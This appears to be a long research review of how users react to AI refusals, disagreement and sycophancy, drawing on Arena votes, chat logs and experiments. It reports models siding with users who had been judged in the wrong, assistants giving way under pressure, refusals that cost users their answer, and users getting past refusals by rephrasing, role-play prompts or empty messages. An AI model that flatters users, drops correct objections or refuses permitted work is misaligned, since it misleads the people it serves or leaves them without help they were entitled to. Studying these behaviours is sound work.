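Arena voters did not favour responses that raised ethical considerations, while people in the other two datasets did. Subject matter probably explains part of this difference. PRISM's organisers encouraged participants to discuss contentious topics such as abortion and religion, where ethical considerations are often part of a good answer. Such considerations would usually be a distraction in a reply to a coding request.

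The results for refusals may also depend on whether the people judging the replies made the request themselves. MultiPref annotators chose the refusing reply slightly more often than not, but they were judging replies to other people's prompts, so a refusal didn't deprive them of an answer they wanted, as it did Arena voters. Their judgment may be more detached, but a developer can learn less from it about how the person making the request would react.

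People may also enjoy criticism more when it is aimed at somebody else. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit readers, most of whom are bystanders, favoured comments that took a critical stance and stressed negative consequences. Participants in Community Alignment, who were rating an AI model's replies in their own conversations, tended to reject such replies.

The table's most direct evidence against pushback is that Arena voters favoured agreement even when it was factually wrong. That finding rests on only about 5% of comparisons, and the AI annotator, Gemini, may have misjudged many of them. Two of the researchers tested Gemini by labelling 101 comparisons themselves. It matched their choice of the more factually correct reply only 64% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They did not test its judgments about agreement with the user. Gemini was much more reliable at spotting refusals,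 so the refusal result in the first row deserves more confidence than the agreement result in the fifth.

### Style control and the Llama 4 Maverick dispute

If voters favour long, heavily formatted replies, a model can rise on the leaderboard without giving better answers. Arena's team published a correction for style in August 2024 and one for sentiment in April 2025, as Findeis and colleagues note. Such corrections add variables to the Bradley-Terry model that converts votes into scores. With length as the only addition, the formula becomes

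P(A beats B) = exp(a + c × d) / (exp(a + c × d) + exp(b))

The new term d measures how much longer A's reply is than B's, and c is the weight on d that best fits the votes. Fitting all the terms together makes a and b estimates of how the models would compare if their replies were equally long. Terms for formatting and tone can be added in the same way, each with its own weight.

Miroyan and colleagues used this method on Search Arena and estimated c at 0.334 for length. A model whose replies were always one unit longer on their scale would beat an otherwise equal model 58% of the time, and its uncorrected score would be 58 points higher on the usual leaderboard scale. The weight was less than half as large for simple factual questions, where people have less use for a long answer.

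The correction applies regardless of why people prefer longer replies, so it also removes credit for the useful material that makes some of them longer. Refusals are usually short, so a length correction may restore some of the points that a refusing model lost, even though voters objected to the refusal and not to its brevity. It wouldn't restore all of them, because the studies by Pasch and by Movva and colleagues both found large penalties for refusing after allowing for length.

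Correcting for sentiment is even harder to get right. A sentiment variable can adjust for the warm tone of an assistant's praise for a bad plan, but it would miss an endorsement of the same plan in neutral language.

A dispute over Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 drew attention to how much style can differ between versions of a model. Meta released the public version on 5 April, around the time Arena was testing a related experimental version. Some users reported that the two behaved differently. TechCrunch called Meta's benchmarks for its new models "a bit misleading" in a headline.

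Arena's team later released replies from the experimental version that users had voted on. Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the public model and compared the replies. The Arena version was more verbose and enthusiastic, engaged more actively with the user, and used more bold and italic text. Strength values for these differences ranged from 0.95 to 0.97, out of a maximum of 1, so the differences appeared in almost every pair of replies.

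Length and structured formatting were also the traits that Arena voters had favoured most in the 2024 data. Enthusiasm was only weakly connected with their votes, so it isn't clear that the whole change in personality helped. The versions differed most in manner, and the Arena version's tone was only slightly less avoidant, so the episode is better evidence about style than about willingness to comply. Refusals may still have affected the model's rank, because a version of Maverick, probably the Arena one judging by its label, fell five places when Movva and colleagues recalculated the ranking.

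### What votes can show about pushback

Arena voters rarely have to choose between a reply that challenges them and one that doesn't. Movva and colleagues could describe 22 features on Arena, and none concerned agreeing or disagreeing with the user. Findeis and colleagues found that one reply agreed with the user more than the other did in only 11% of comparisons. If both models raise the same objection, or both miss the problem, the vote depends on other differences between the replies.

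When only one reply objects, the voter has to decide at once whether the objection is right, and voters are easily impressed by signs of reliability. In Search Arena, people favoured replies with more supporting citations (weight 0.285), but they favoured replies with more irrelevant citations almost as strongly (0.273). A confident reply that lists sources might therefore beat a correct objection that cites none.

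Miroyan and colleagues also had three experts judge 100 comparisons, and the experts agreed with the users in 68% of those that were not ties. The researchers do not treat the disagreements as errors, because only the user knows what she wanted from her prompt. This is reasonable for a choice between two styles of story, but weaker for pushback, because a user may know exactly what she wants and still be wrong about whether it will work.

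Like paid participants, Arena users judge a reply before acting on it, and many never will act on it. They may therefore undervalue an objection that later proves right. But the lack of consequences could also make criticism easier to take, since someone who invents a business plan to test two models has no reason to be hurt when one rejects it. Votes therefore can't show whether people with real plans would want the objection, and could either understate or overstate how many would.

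Arena's format could still provide a better test. Researchers could collect prompts that contain a checkable false claim and pair a reply that corrects the claim with one that accepts it, keeping length and tone the same. They could tell half the voters beforehand that the claim is false. If those voters chose the correction much more often than the other voters did, most of the apparent preference for agreement would come from people not noticing the mistake.

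## Whether refused users leave the conversation

Unlike on Arena, a user who gets a refusal in an ordinary chat has no second answer to turn to. She can rephrase the request, ask for something else or stop writing. Two public collections of real conversations record what people did. WildChat comes from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to let researchers publish their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from LMSYS's demonstration site. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, consider WildChat closer to everyday use because visitors to the LMSYS site often came to test the models.

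Users of Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal than after an answer. Kireyev estimates the effect of the refusals themselves at only about 3 points. The raw gap is larger because models mostly refuse risky prompts, and people who send such prompts are less likely to continue the conversation regardless of the reply.

### A natural experiment in the logs

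Kireyev's method, RAW, relies on models generating text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. In the GPT-4-Turbo logs, ten conversations open with an identical request for a cartoon episode in which one character hypnotises another. The model refused nine times and wrote the episode once. If chance decided which users were refused, comparing them with users who got an answer is close to running an experiment.

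The treatment, T, is 1 if the first reply is a refusal and 0 if it isn't. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the user sends another message after that reply. Kireyev estimates

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

Y(1) is what a user would do after a refusal, and Y(0) is what the same user would do after an answer. The condition T = 1 limits the average to conversations in which the model refused. An estimate of −0.10 would mean that refusals lowered by 10 percentage points the share of these users who wrote again. Nobody can observe Y(0) for a user who got a refusal, so it has to be estimated from users who sent similar prompts and got answers.

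Matching compares each refused prompt with a nearly identical one that the model answered. Kireyev judges similarity by the prompts' meaning and their risk scores from OpenAI's moderation tool. An invented log of 200 conversations shows why matching matters.

| Prompt | Refused | Of these, wrote again | Answered | Of these, wrote again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent story | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
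| Question about medicines | 20 | 10 (50%) | 80 | 48 (60%) |

Overall, 26% of refused users wrote again, compared with 54% of users who were not refused, an apparent loss of 28 points. But within each kind of prompt the loss is only 10 points, which is the estimate that matching users by prompt type would give.

Matching discards any prompt without a close partner. Kireyev's main estimates therefore use a "doubly robust" method that keeps every conversation and relies on two statistical models. One predicts the chance, m, that a user would write again after an answer. The other predicts the chance, e, that the assistant would refuse the prompt. The estimate is

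[sum over refused (Y − m) − sum over answered (Y − m) × e / (1 − e)] / number refused

Suppose the first model wrongly predicts that 40% of people would write again after getting their violent story, but is right about medicines. It then predicts that 44 of the 100 refused users would have continued if they had been answered. Only 26 continued, so the first sum is −18. The second sum corrects for the model's mistake. Among the 20 people who got their violent story, 6 wrote again where the model predicted 8, an error of −2. The chance of refusal for these prompts was 0.8, so each error is multiplied by 0.8/0.2, or four, and the second sum is −8. Subtracting this from −18 gives −10, a drop of 10 percentage points among refused users, which is the same result as matching. If the predictions of who continues were right and the refusal chances wrong, the errors in the second sum would average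 out to zero. The method can therefore give the right answer when either model is wrong, but not when both are.

### The results for 15 models

Kireyev studied 15 models in 19 model-dataset combinations, 13 of which gave estimates precise enough to interpret. One excluded model, Llama-2-13b-chat, refused 68% of the risky prompts it received, which left too few answers for comparison. The assistants that refuse most can therefore be the hardest to study this way.

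The last column of the table shows roughly how many refused users would probably have written again if they had got an answer. These numbers are calculated from the study's figures on how much labelling error would cancel each effect.

| Model and dataset | Change after a refusal (points) | 95% interval | Expected to write again after an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (WildChat, risky sample) | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 | 34% |
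| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 (risky sample) | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 | 28% |
| Vicuna-33b (LMSYS) | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 | 30% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024 (risky sample) | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 | 31% |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, general sample) | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 | 18% |
| Vicuna-13b (LMSYS) | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini (risky sample) | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 | 15% |
| Koala-13b (LMSYS) | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 | 11% |
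| GPT-4o (risky sample) | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini (general sample) | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 | 3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (risky sample) | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 | 2% |
| Llama-13b, no chat training (LMSYS) | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 | 8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (risky sample) | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 | 25% |

In seven of the 13 cases, refusals clearly reduced the share of users who wrote again, by about 3 to 17 percentage points. Most people would have stopped after one reply anyway, so these drops represent between a quarter and a half of the users who would otherwise have written again. With the March 2023 version of GPT-4, for example, a refusal cut the share who continued from about 34% to 17%.

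The low starting rates also make some of the six cases with no clear effect harder to interpret. Only about 2% of the refused GPT-4.1-mini users would have continued after an answer, so refusals could barely lower that rate. The lack of a clear effect therefore doesn't show that these users were happy to be refused.

GPT-4o's loss is 7.6 points in WildChat's general sample and 2.9 points in the sample made up only of risky prompts. Kireyev takes this as evidence that the effect of refusing depends on who the users are. Different starting rates explain part of the gap, but the relative loss is still larger in the general sample (42%, compared with 29%). The loss appears to shrink over time across the three GPT-4 versions, but their intervals overlap so much that the trend could be chance.

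### What people write after a refusal

GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model whose refusals appeared to make users noticeably more likely to write again, but the interval includes zero, and Kireyev attributes the estimate to persistent users. Matching alone put the increase at 7.0 points, and this fell to 1.9 when Kireyev paired only conversations from different users. Of the messages with text that followed a refusal, 78% retried the request or escalated it, for example by telling the model to play a character without rules. That figure excludes empty messages, which made up 41% of all messages after a refusal. An empty message makes the model reply again, and in a spot check it often then produced what it had just refused.

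Users of the other models behaved similarly, though they rarely sent empty messages. Across all 13 cases, users retried or rephrased the request in 58% of the non-empty messages they sent after a refusal, and tried to get around the model's rules in another 20%. They complained in 8%, compared with 1% after an answer. Kireyev therefore considers the loss of satisfied use to be at least as large as the measured losses, because many of the people who stayed were still arguing about the refusal.

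Other studies suggest that sending another message is a poor sign of satisfaction. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants reported that the assistant had failed them in 30% of conversations with follow-up prompts, compared with 12% of those that ended after one exchange. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) found that satisfaction fell as conversations grew longer, because users spent more of each conversation correcting mistakes.

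Refusals look less unpopular when judged by users' explicit reactions. Liu and colleagues compared replies that drew negative feedback with replies that drew praise and with a random sample. Refusals made up less than 3% of every group, and their share barely differed between groups. But each group had only 1,000 replies, and the WildChat groups contained fewer than ten refusals each. Feedback is also uncommon. According to *WildReward* (2026), about 82% of follow-up messages in WildChat express no opinion of the previous reply, and people who leave in annoyance write nothing.

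### Leaving a conversation and leaving an assistant

Users can leave a conversation and keep using the assistant in a new one. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, traced how WildChat users revised their requests for stories. When a prompt revised an earlier one, the earlier version was in a different conversation 94% of the time. On sensitive subjects, 17% of the prompts that followed a refusal repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% after other replies. Among people who tried repeating a prompt in both the old conversation and a new one, it got past the refusal 7% of the time in the old conversation and 28% of the time in the new one.

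RAW counts a person as lost if they leave a conversation after a refusal and try again in a new one. In three of the largest WildChat samples, both conversations in 77% to 84% of Kireyev's matched pairs came from the same internet address, so many pairs probably involve one person sending the same prompt twice. One GPT-4-Turbo user dropped the conversation in which the model refused and continued the one in which it answered. RAW records this as a refusal driving someone away, though the user may only have tried again. Matching conversations from different users gave losses at least as large for GPT-4-Turbo, but the prompts were less alike, and those users could also have restarted elsewhere. Even if RAW misses some people who are annoyed by refusals, it may therefore overstate how many leave because of them.

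Some users stop because they accept the refusal, while others switch to a different assistant. A log would show both as conversations that ended. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who had turned to AI models for mental health support, one participant came to see being shut down as a sign of "getting too worked up", while another switched from ChatGPT to Gemini.

None of this evidence measures how many people cancel a subscription. Kireyev cites research by Li and colleagues (2020) on a banking chatbot, where about 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failure to make progress. That suggests one bad exchange can matter, but those users were trying to do their banking, and the failures were not refusals on principle.

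### How far to trust the estimates

RAW assumes that, once prompts match in meaning and risk, nothing else affects both the chance of a refusal and the chance that the user continues. A small difference in wording could break this assumption if it makes a refusal more likely and also reflects a more determined user. For four of the seven clear losses, such a hidden factor would have to at least triple the odds of a refusal between matched prompts to explain the result. The other three are less secure, and the Vicuna-13b loss shrank to 1.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when a different classifier identified the refusals.

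The seven losses concern models now two to three years old, on free sites that attracted enthusiasts and testers. All the prompts were in English and received at least a slight risk score. A company shouldn't apply the figures to its own customers, but it could run the method on its own logs. Kireyev estimates that labelling costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. If the company also linked each customer's conversations, it could see who came back the next day.

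### When the assistant disagrees

Far fewer log studies examine pushback. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) covers 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Among users who replied, 20.5% objected after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. They objected by expressing doubt, rejecting what the assistant had said or repeating their own view. In a smaller sample that included users who never replied, users left only slightly more often after a challenge.

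Real users objected only somewhat less often when the assistant's challenge was correct. They objected to 19% of the challenges that an AI judge considered correct and 24% of those it considered incorrect. With a second judge's ratings, the gap was wider, at 14% and 27%, so users may be somewhat better at recognising a correct challenge than the first figures suggest.

Huang's main purpose was to test simulated users, which are language models that play the part of a person. Developers use them because they are cheaper than recruiting people. Each simulator received the same conversation as the real user and generated the next message.

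| Who replied | Objected after a challenge | Objected after an endorsement | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

Luna, the main simulator, objected equally often whether or not the assistant had agreed with it, and reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing the same user, corrected the claim.

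The size of Luna's error is uncertain. After a challenge, Luna often wrote that the assistant had misunderstood its request. If all those messages counted as objections, the gap between Luna and real users would disappear. Huang tested the Claude models on only about 200 conversations. Sonnet and Opus reacted to disagreement much more like people did, but objected about twice as often after a challenge. The results for Haiku were too imprecise to distinguish it from either Luna or real users.

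This is a serious weakness in tests that replace people with simulators. A developer who tried a more argumentative assistant on Luna might conclude that users don't mind disagreement. A sycophancy test that used Luna would have a related weakness, because most of the claims Luna disputes are wrong. An assistant could pass by backing down only when it had made a mistake, without facing a user who is wrong and keeps insisting.

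Simulated users are also poor at imitating how real users leave a conversation. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Among customers who never bought anything, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Simulated customers kept considering the offer where real ones said they were busy and stopped replying. Telling the simulator it could lose interest did not solve the problem, because it then portrayed eventual buyers as too reluctant.

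## Agreement and disagreement in conversation experiments

Experiments can test reactions to disagreement more directly than conversation logs can, by randomly assigning people an assistant that agrees with them or one that doesn't. In most such experiments, people rate the disagreeing assistant lower. But an assistant that disagrees often sounds colder too, so people may be reacting to its tone.

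### Taking sides in a personal conflict

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, report three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. They first measured how often 11 language models take the user's side, partly using 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether they behaved badly. Readers had ruled against the poster in all of these posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them on average.

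In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four such conflicts and read a single reply, which either took their side or said they were in the wrong. One experiment (804 people) also varied the tone of the reply, and the other (801 people) varied whether participants were told that a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with an assistant over eight rounds of chat.

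According to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o had sided with the poster in all four imagined conflicts, and the researchers used those responses as the agreeing replies. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each one to find the poster at fault, using a Reddit commenter's arguments. For the live chats, they instructed GPT-4o to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The agreeing version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do.

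The table shows the study's estimates of how much agreement changed people's answers, compared with disagreement. The scales run up to 7.

| What people rated | Tone experiment | Source experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
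| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Agreement changed people's view of their own conduct more than their view of the assistant. In the live chats, it made them 25% more convinced that they were in the right, but only 13% more likely to say they would return to the assistant. In a small writing task, participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those the assistant had disagreed with, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had agreed with.

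The effect on willingness to make amends was much weaker in the live chats than in the imagined conflicts. People know far more about their own quarrels than about one they read in a short Reddit post, so a chatbot's verdict probably influences them less when the quarrel is their own.

Disagreement, which still gives the user an answer, also seems to put users off much less than refusal does. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, a direct refusal lowered willingness to use the chatbot again by about 3 points on a 7-point scale. Disagreement in the live chats lowered the likelihood of returning by 0.6 points, about a fifth as much. The two studies asked different people about different things, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

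The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to this stated likelihood of returning. Cheng and colleagues write that sycophancy drives engagement, but they did not track whether participants came back.

### Approval or blame whatever the facts

In the live chats, the disagreeing assistant had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified and immoral, whatever the user described. An assistant whose support depended on what the user had done would have supported some of these people and criticised others. Participants who were condemned for behaving reasonably had good reason to trust the assistant less. These chats therefore show that people prefer an assistant that always approves to one that always blames, which is a weaker finding than a preference for flattery over honest judgment.

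The imagined conflicts are better evidence on that point, because Reddit readers agreed that the poster was in the wrong. Participants rated the disagreeing reply lower even though most outsiders would have agreed with it. But participants did not know the readers' verdict, so they had only the reply's own arguments to persuade them that it was fair.

The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Without that comparison, the gap in conviction could mean that agreement made people surer of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or both.

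Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes an experiment by Atamer, Pinto and colleagues at the University of Michigan. Each of 482 US adults considered one of three hypothetical dilemmas with no right answer, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated, then made a choice and rated how strongly they believed in it. An AI reply either supported or challenged their reasoning, and they rated their confidence again.

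Agreement made participants more confident, while being challenged did not significantly reduce their confidence. If people reacted the same way in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, much of the gap in conviction came from agreement making people more certain. The university's account gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show how much the two reactions differed.

When the AI challenged them, the Michigan participants found it more machine-like and less able to understand emotions, and they were less interested in using AI for similar conversations. The researchers suggest that people may discount what a disagreeing AI tells them. That is possible, but these participants had made no mistake to correct, and someone can listen to a good argument for leaving a partner and still decide to forgive him.

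### Did people think the flattering assistant was objective?

Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described both kinds of AI as objective at the same rate, according to Stanford University's press release, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. The release concludes that users could not tell when an assistant was being too agreeable.

This finding from the 2025 preprint rests on participants' written impressions. Remarks that the assistant was "fair" or had given an "honest assessment" were about as common for the agreeing assistant as for the disagreeing one. This suggests that taking the user's side did not make the assistant seem less fair. Participants may still have noticed the bias, because nobody asked them which way the assistant leaned, and a person who never mentions objectivity may have no view on it.

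In the source experiment, the researchers also measured how objective people thought the adviser was. Agreement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser more objective, making them surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They may have trusted the verdict because the adviser seemed objective, or called the adviser objective because they liked the verdict.

### Four versions of the same assistant

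In a survey by Coelho and Hale, people asked what they want from AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Naveed and Fain (2026) cite this survey in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* and test whether people also give higher ratings to an assistant whose instructions put accuracy first.

The experiment used four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and to change its position only when given a real reason. The mildly sycophantic version led with agreement and raised concerns gently. The strongly sycophantic version supported the user even when it had doubts, and gave way if the user objected.

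The researchers first gave each version two automated tests. One used general knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, without any pressure. In the other, a simulated user kept defending a wrong or alternative answer to questions from TruthfulQA. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one version and rated it from 1 to 5. The last two columns show how much higher participants rated the other versions than the objective one, after statistical adjustment.

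| Version | Correct without pressure | Correct after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

All four versions had about the same knowledge, but they differed greatly in how consistently their answers reflected it. The objective version was the most reliable and the least liked. Its average rating for respect was 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. Participants also trusted it about half a point less than the baseline.

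But the participants had no chance to benefit from its accuracy, because the questions they discussed have no verifiably correct answers. They were debating whether to adopt a four-day week, ban single-use plastics and moderate social media more strictly. Naveed and Fain say that the results do not show people knowingly preferring wrong answers. The participants were rating a debating partner, and they preferred one that was easier to talk to.

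Making the assistant more sycophantic than the baseline did not increase users' approval. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a gain of a quarter of a point, but estimated satisfaction was slightly lower for the two sycophantic versions than for the baseline.

One likely reason is that the baseline was already very agreeable, perhaps because developers train models on users' approval. In three tests of whether a model echoes a user's stated views, it did so 72% to 80% of the time. Making such a model even more flattering might not raise its ratings, but making it as strict as the objective version would probably lower them.

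Discussions averaged 3.4 exchanges, with no significant difference between versions. This is weak evidence about engagement, because participants were asked to complete at least four exchanges and advised to finish within six or seven, though a fault in the interface let some stop sooner.

### Feedback on people's own writing

Another 198 people used the four versions to improve two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They wrote a draft alone, asked for feedback at least twice and made the changes themselves. A different AI model then scored the drafts from 0 to 5, with no information about which version each writer had used.

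Drafts improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points, with no detectable difference in final quality between versions of the assistant. People who worked with the objective version added an average of 15 words, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic version.

Flattery may still harm written work. All four versions had the same extra instructions to look for problems with clarity, grammar and completeness, so even the most sycophantic version had a reason to criticise. The emails were also short and simple, which gave the assistant less opportunity to let a serious error pass than a weak business plan would.

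The ratings in the table come from the policy discussions, so they don't show whether people mind criticism less when they have asked for feedback on something they want to improve.

### An assistant that shares the user's opinion

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, asked 1,000 people in the United Kingdom to spend three to five minutes discussing a public issue with GPT-5, such as space exploration, higher taxes for the rich or quotas for women in leadership positions. The researchers first measured each participant's opinion and personality. They then randomly assigned the assistant to argue for or against the proposal and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert.

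People rated an assistant that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy, persuasive and satisfying. They did not give higher ratings to one that shared their personality. Introverts trusted the introverted assistant less than extroverts did, possibly because it left them to keep the conversation going.

Eder and colleagues found that a shared opinion raised trust modestly, by about 0.22 standard deviations when the assistant's position was one standard deviation closer to the participant's own. In the live chats by Cheng and colleagues, agreement raised the two kinds of trust by roughly 0.3 standard deviations, judging by the confidence intervals. The measures differ because Eder and colleagues used a sliding scale of agreement and Cheng and colleagues compared two extremes. In neither study does agreement alone appear to determine whether people trust an assistant.

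Eder and colleagues also found that people were about equally satisfied overall with the supportive and the critical assistant. Their satisfaction depended on whether they shared the assistant's criticism. For example, people who thought space exploration was a waste of money were happier with an assistant that criticized it.

In other settings, agreement may not increase trust and can even reduce it. Here the assistant took a fixed side on a matter of opinion, and most people had little reason to want one that disagreed with them.

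### Do people reject what they dislike hearing?

Eder and colleagues found that participants thought the assistant was more persuasive when it shared their view. But comparing opinions before and after the conversation showed that people moved further towards the assistant's position if they had started out opposed to it. This shift points against the Michigan researchers' suspicion that people dismiss disagreement.

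Some of this movement may be a statistical artefact, because people who happen to give an unusually extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, even without a conversation in between. The study had no group that skipped the chat, so it can't separate this effect from persuasion. Eder and colleagues did check how many people had started at the end of the scale and so couldn't become more extreme, and found only 3%.

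Evidence on political views is also mixed. According to Naveed and Fain, Rathje and colleagues found in 2025 that political conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Naveed and Fain themselves found no significant difference between their four versions in how often people changed their opinions or in the average change in confidence.

Their less direct measures fit the earlier finding better. Opinions moved away from the neutral point in 19% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 26% to 28% for the others. Confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% with the baseline, though the overall difference among the four versions narrowly missed statistical significance. An effect like the one Rathje and colleagues describe may have existed but been too small to detect with 200 people.

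The type of question probably explains part of the conflict with the Michigan result. A few minutes of argument about space exploration may give people facts they hadn't considered, but they learn little about their own relationship from a single message about whether to forgive an unfaithful partner. The Michigan study also measured confidence in a choice, while Eder and colleagues measured agreement with several statements, and agreement can shift slightly without anyone changing sides.

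A low rating is therefore poor evidence that pushback has failed. The woman with the meal-delivery plan might be irritated by an assistant that questions her figure of 2,000 subscribers, give it two stars and still lower the figure. Whether that helped her would depend on whether the objection was right. Eder and colleagues assigned their assistant's opinions at random, so being persuaded by it was not evidence of good judgment.

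### Separating disagreement from tone

Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their design can't distinguish the effect of agreement from that of style, because the objective version differed from the sycophantic versions in both. It was instructed to skip unnecessary praise, keep its replies brief and point out flawed assumptions even when nobody had asked, while the sycophantic versions were instructed to be warm and supportive. Participants who rated the objective version lower might have disliked its opinions, its curtness, its unsolicited corrections or the lack of compliments.

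The sizes of the penalties give some reason to suspect that style mattered. Compared with the baseline, the objective version lost 16% of the scale on satisfaction and 20% on respect. The condemning assistant in Cheng and colleagues' live chats lost 10% on likelihood of returning and 8% on quality. It would be odd if people minded a different view of plastics more than being told they had behaved immorally. But the studies asked different questions, and the margins of error for satisfaction and likelihood of returning overlap, so this comparison is only suggestive.

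The tone experiment by Cheng and colleagues is a more direct test of whether a cold tone explains the lower ratings for disagreement. GPT-4o rewrote the agreeing and disagreeing replies in the voice of a close friend, keeping the content the same. Participants read either this warm version or a neutral one. Agreement still led to higher ratings, and tone alone had no significant effect on any of them. Coldness therefore can't fully explain the lower ratings, and people seem to mind the disagreement itself.

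Tone changed how much agreement affected trust in the assistant's integrity. Assuming the researchers coded their model in the usual way, agreement raised this trust by 0.61 points when the reply was neutral but by only 0.04 points when it was warm. People therefore trusted a warm assistant's integrity about equally whether it took their side or told them they were in the wrong. This result is tentative because the range of plausible values for the difference extends almost to zero and the study found no similar pattern for the other ratings.

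Eder and colleagues' experiment also varied opinion and manner separately. Participants rated the extroverted assistant 0.39 points warmer than the introverted one on a 5-point scale, but not significantly more competent or trustworthy. A shared opinion raised all three ratings, including warmth, even though the instructions about the assistant's personality were independent of its opinion. Users' warmth ratings therefore partly reflect whether the assistant agreed with them, so researchers can't use those ratings alone to separate tone from agreement.

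Neither experiment varied how bluntly the assistant disagreed. In the imagined conflicts, the disagreeing replies told people outright that they were wrong, in either a friendly or a neutral voice. Many human advisers would be less direct, perhaps describing how the other person probably felt or asking what the user would do next time, and would let users decide for themselves whether they had been wrong. Users might rate such replies higher but also find them easier to ignore.

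In the tone experiment, warmth did not detectably weaken the effect of criticism. People who read the friendly version were about as ready to accept fault and make amends as those who read the neutral one. An assistant that questions a user's sales forecast therefore has little reason to be curt. It can mention any strengths of the plan and then explain just as clearly that nothing supports the figure of 2,000.

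## Unsolicited correction, warnings and moral comment

People who complain that an assistant preaches may be objecting to different things. Suppose the woman with the meal-delivery business asks for a web page telling customers that cooked rice keeps for ten days in the fridge. An assistant that tells her rice doesn't keep that long is correcting a false premise. If she asks for a menu and the assistant points out that it doesn't mention the peanuts in one dish, the assistant is flagging a risk. If it also suggests a vegan option, it is offering advice she didn't ask for. And if she asks how much notice customers usually give to cancel, and it replies that it is important not to trap people in subscriptions, it is judging her motives.

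The correction and the peanut warning help with what she asked for, because without them the page would be wrong and the menu unsafe. A warning is less useful if the risk is remote or she obviously knows about it. The vegan option may be a good idea, but the menu is complete without it. The remark about subscriptions gives her nothing she can use and implies that she meant to cheat people. The remark might protect her customers if she did mean to cheat them, but nothing in her question suggested that.

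### How wording assigns blame

*You Shouldn't Have Asked*, published in August 2026, examines the wording of refusals. It tested 16 models on 200 harmful prompts each and distinguished refusals that cite the assistant's own rules, such as "My guidelines don't allow this," from those that call the request wrong, such as "this would hurt people." Citing rules attributes the limit to the company. Only 6% of refusals did this, while most gave ethical reasons.

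The researchers interpret ethical reasons as shifting blame onto the user. That interpretation is a little too strong, because the category includes any statement that an act is harmful or illegal. A user can learn that her plan is illegal without feeling accused of wanting to break the law.

Other wording comes closer to judging the person. When a prompt asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, one model refused and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. The researchers counted this as empathy but noted that such concern can also imply the user is mentally ill. Models showed the most sympathy to prompts about suicide and self-harm, yet about 40% of refusals of those prompts still presented the request as wrong.

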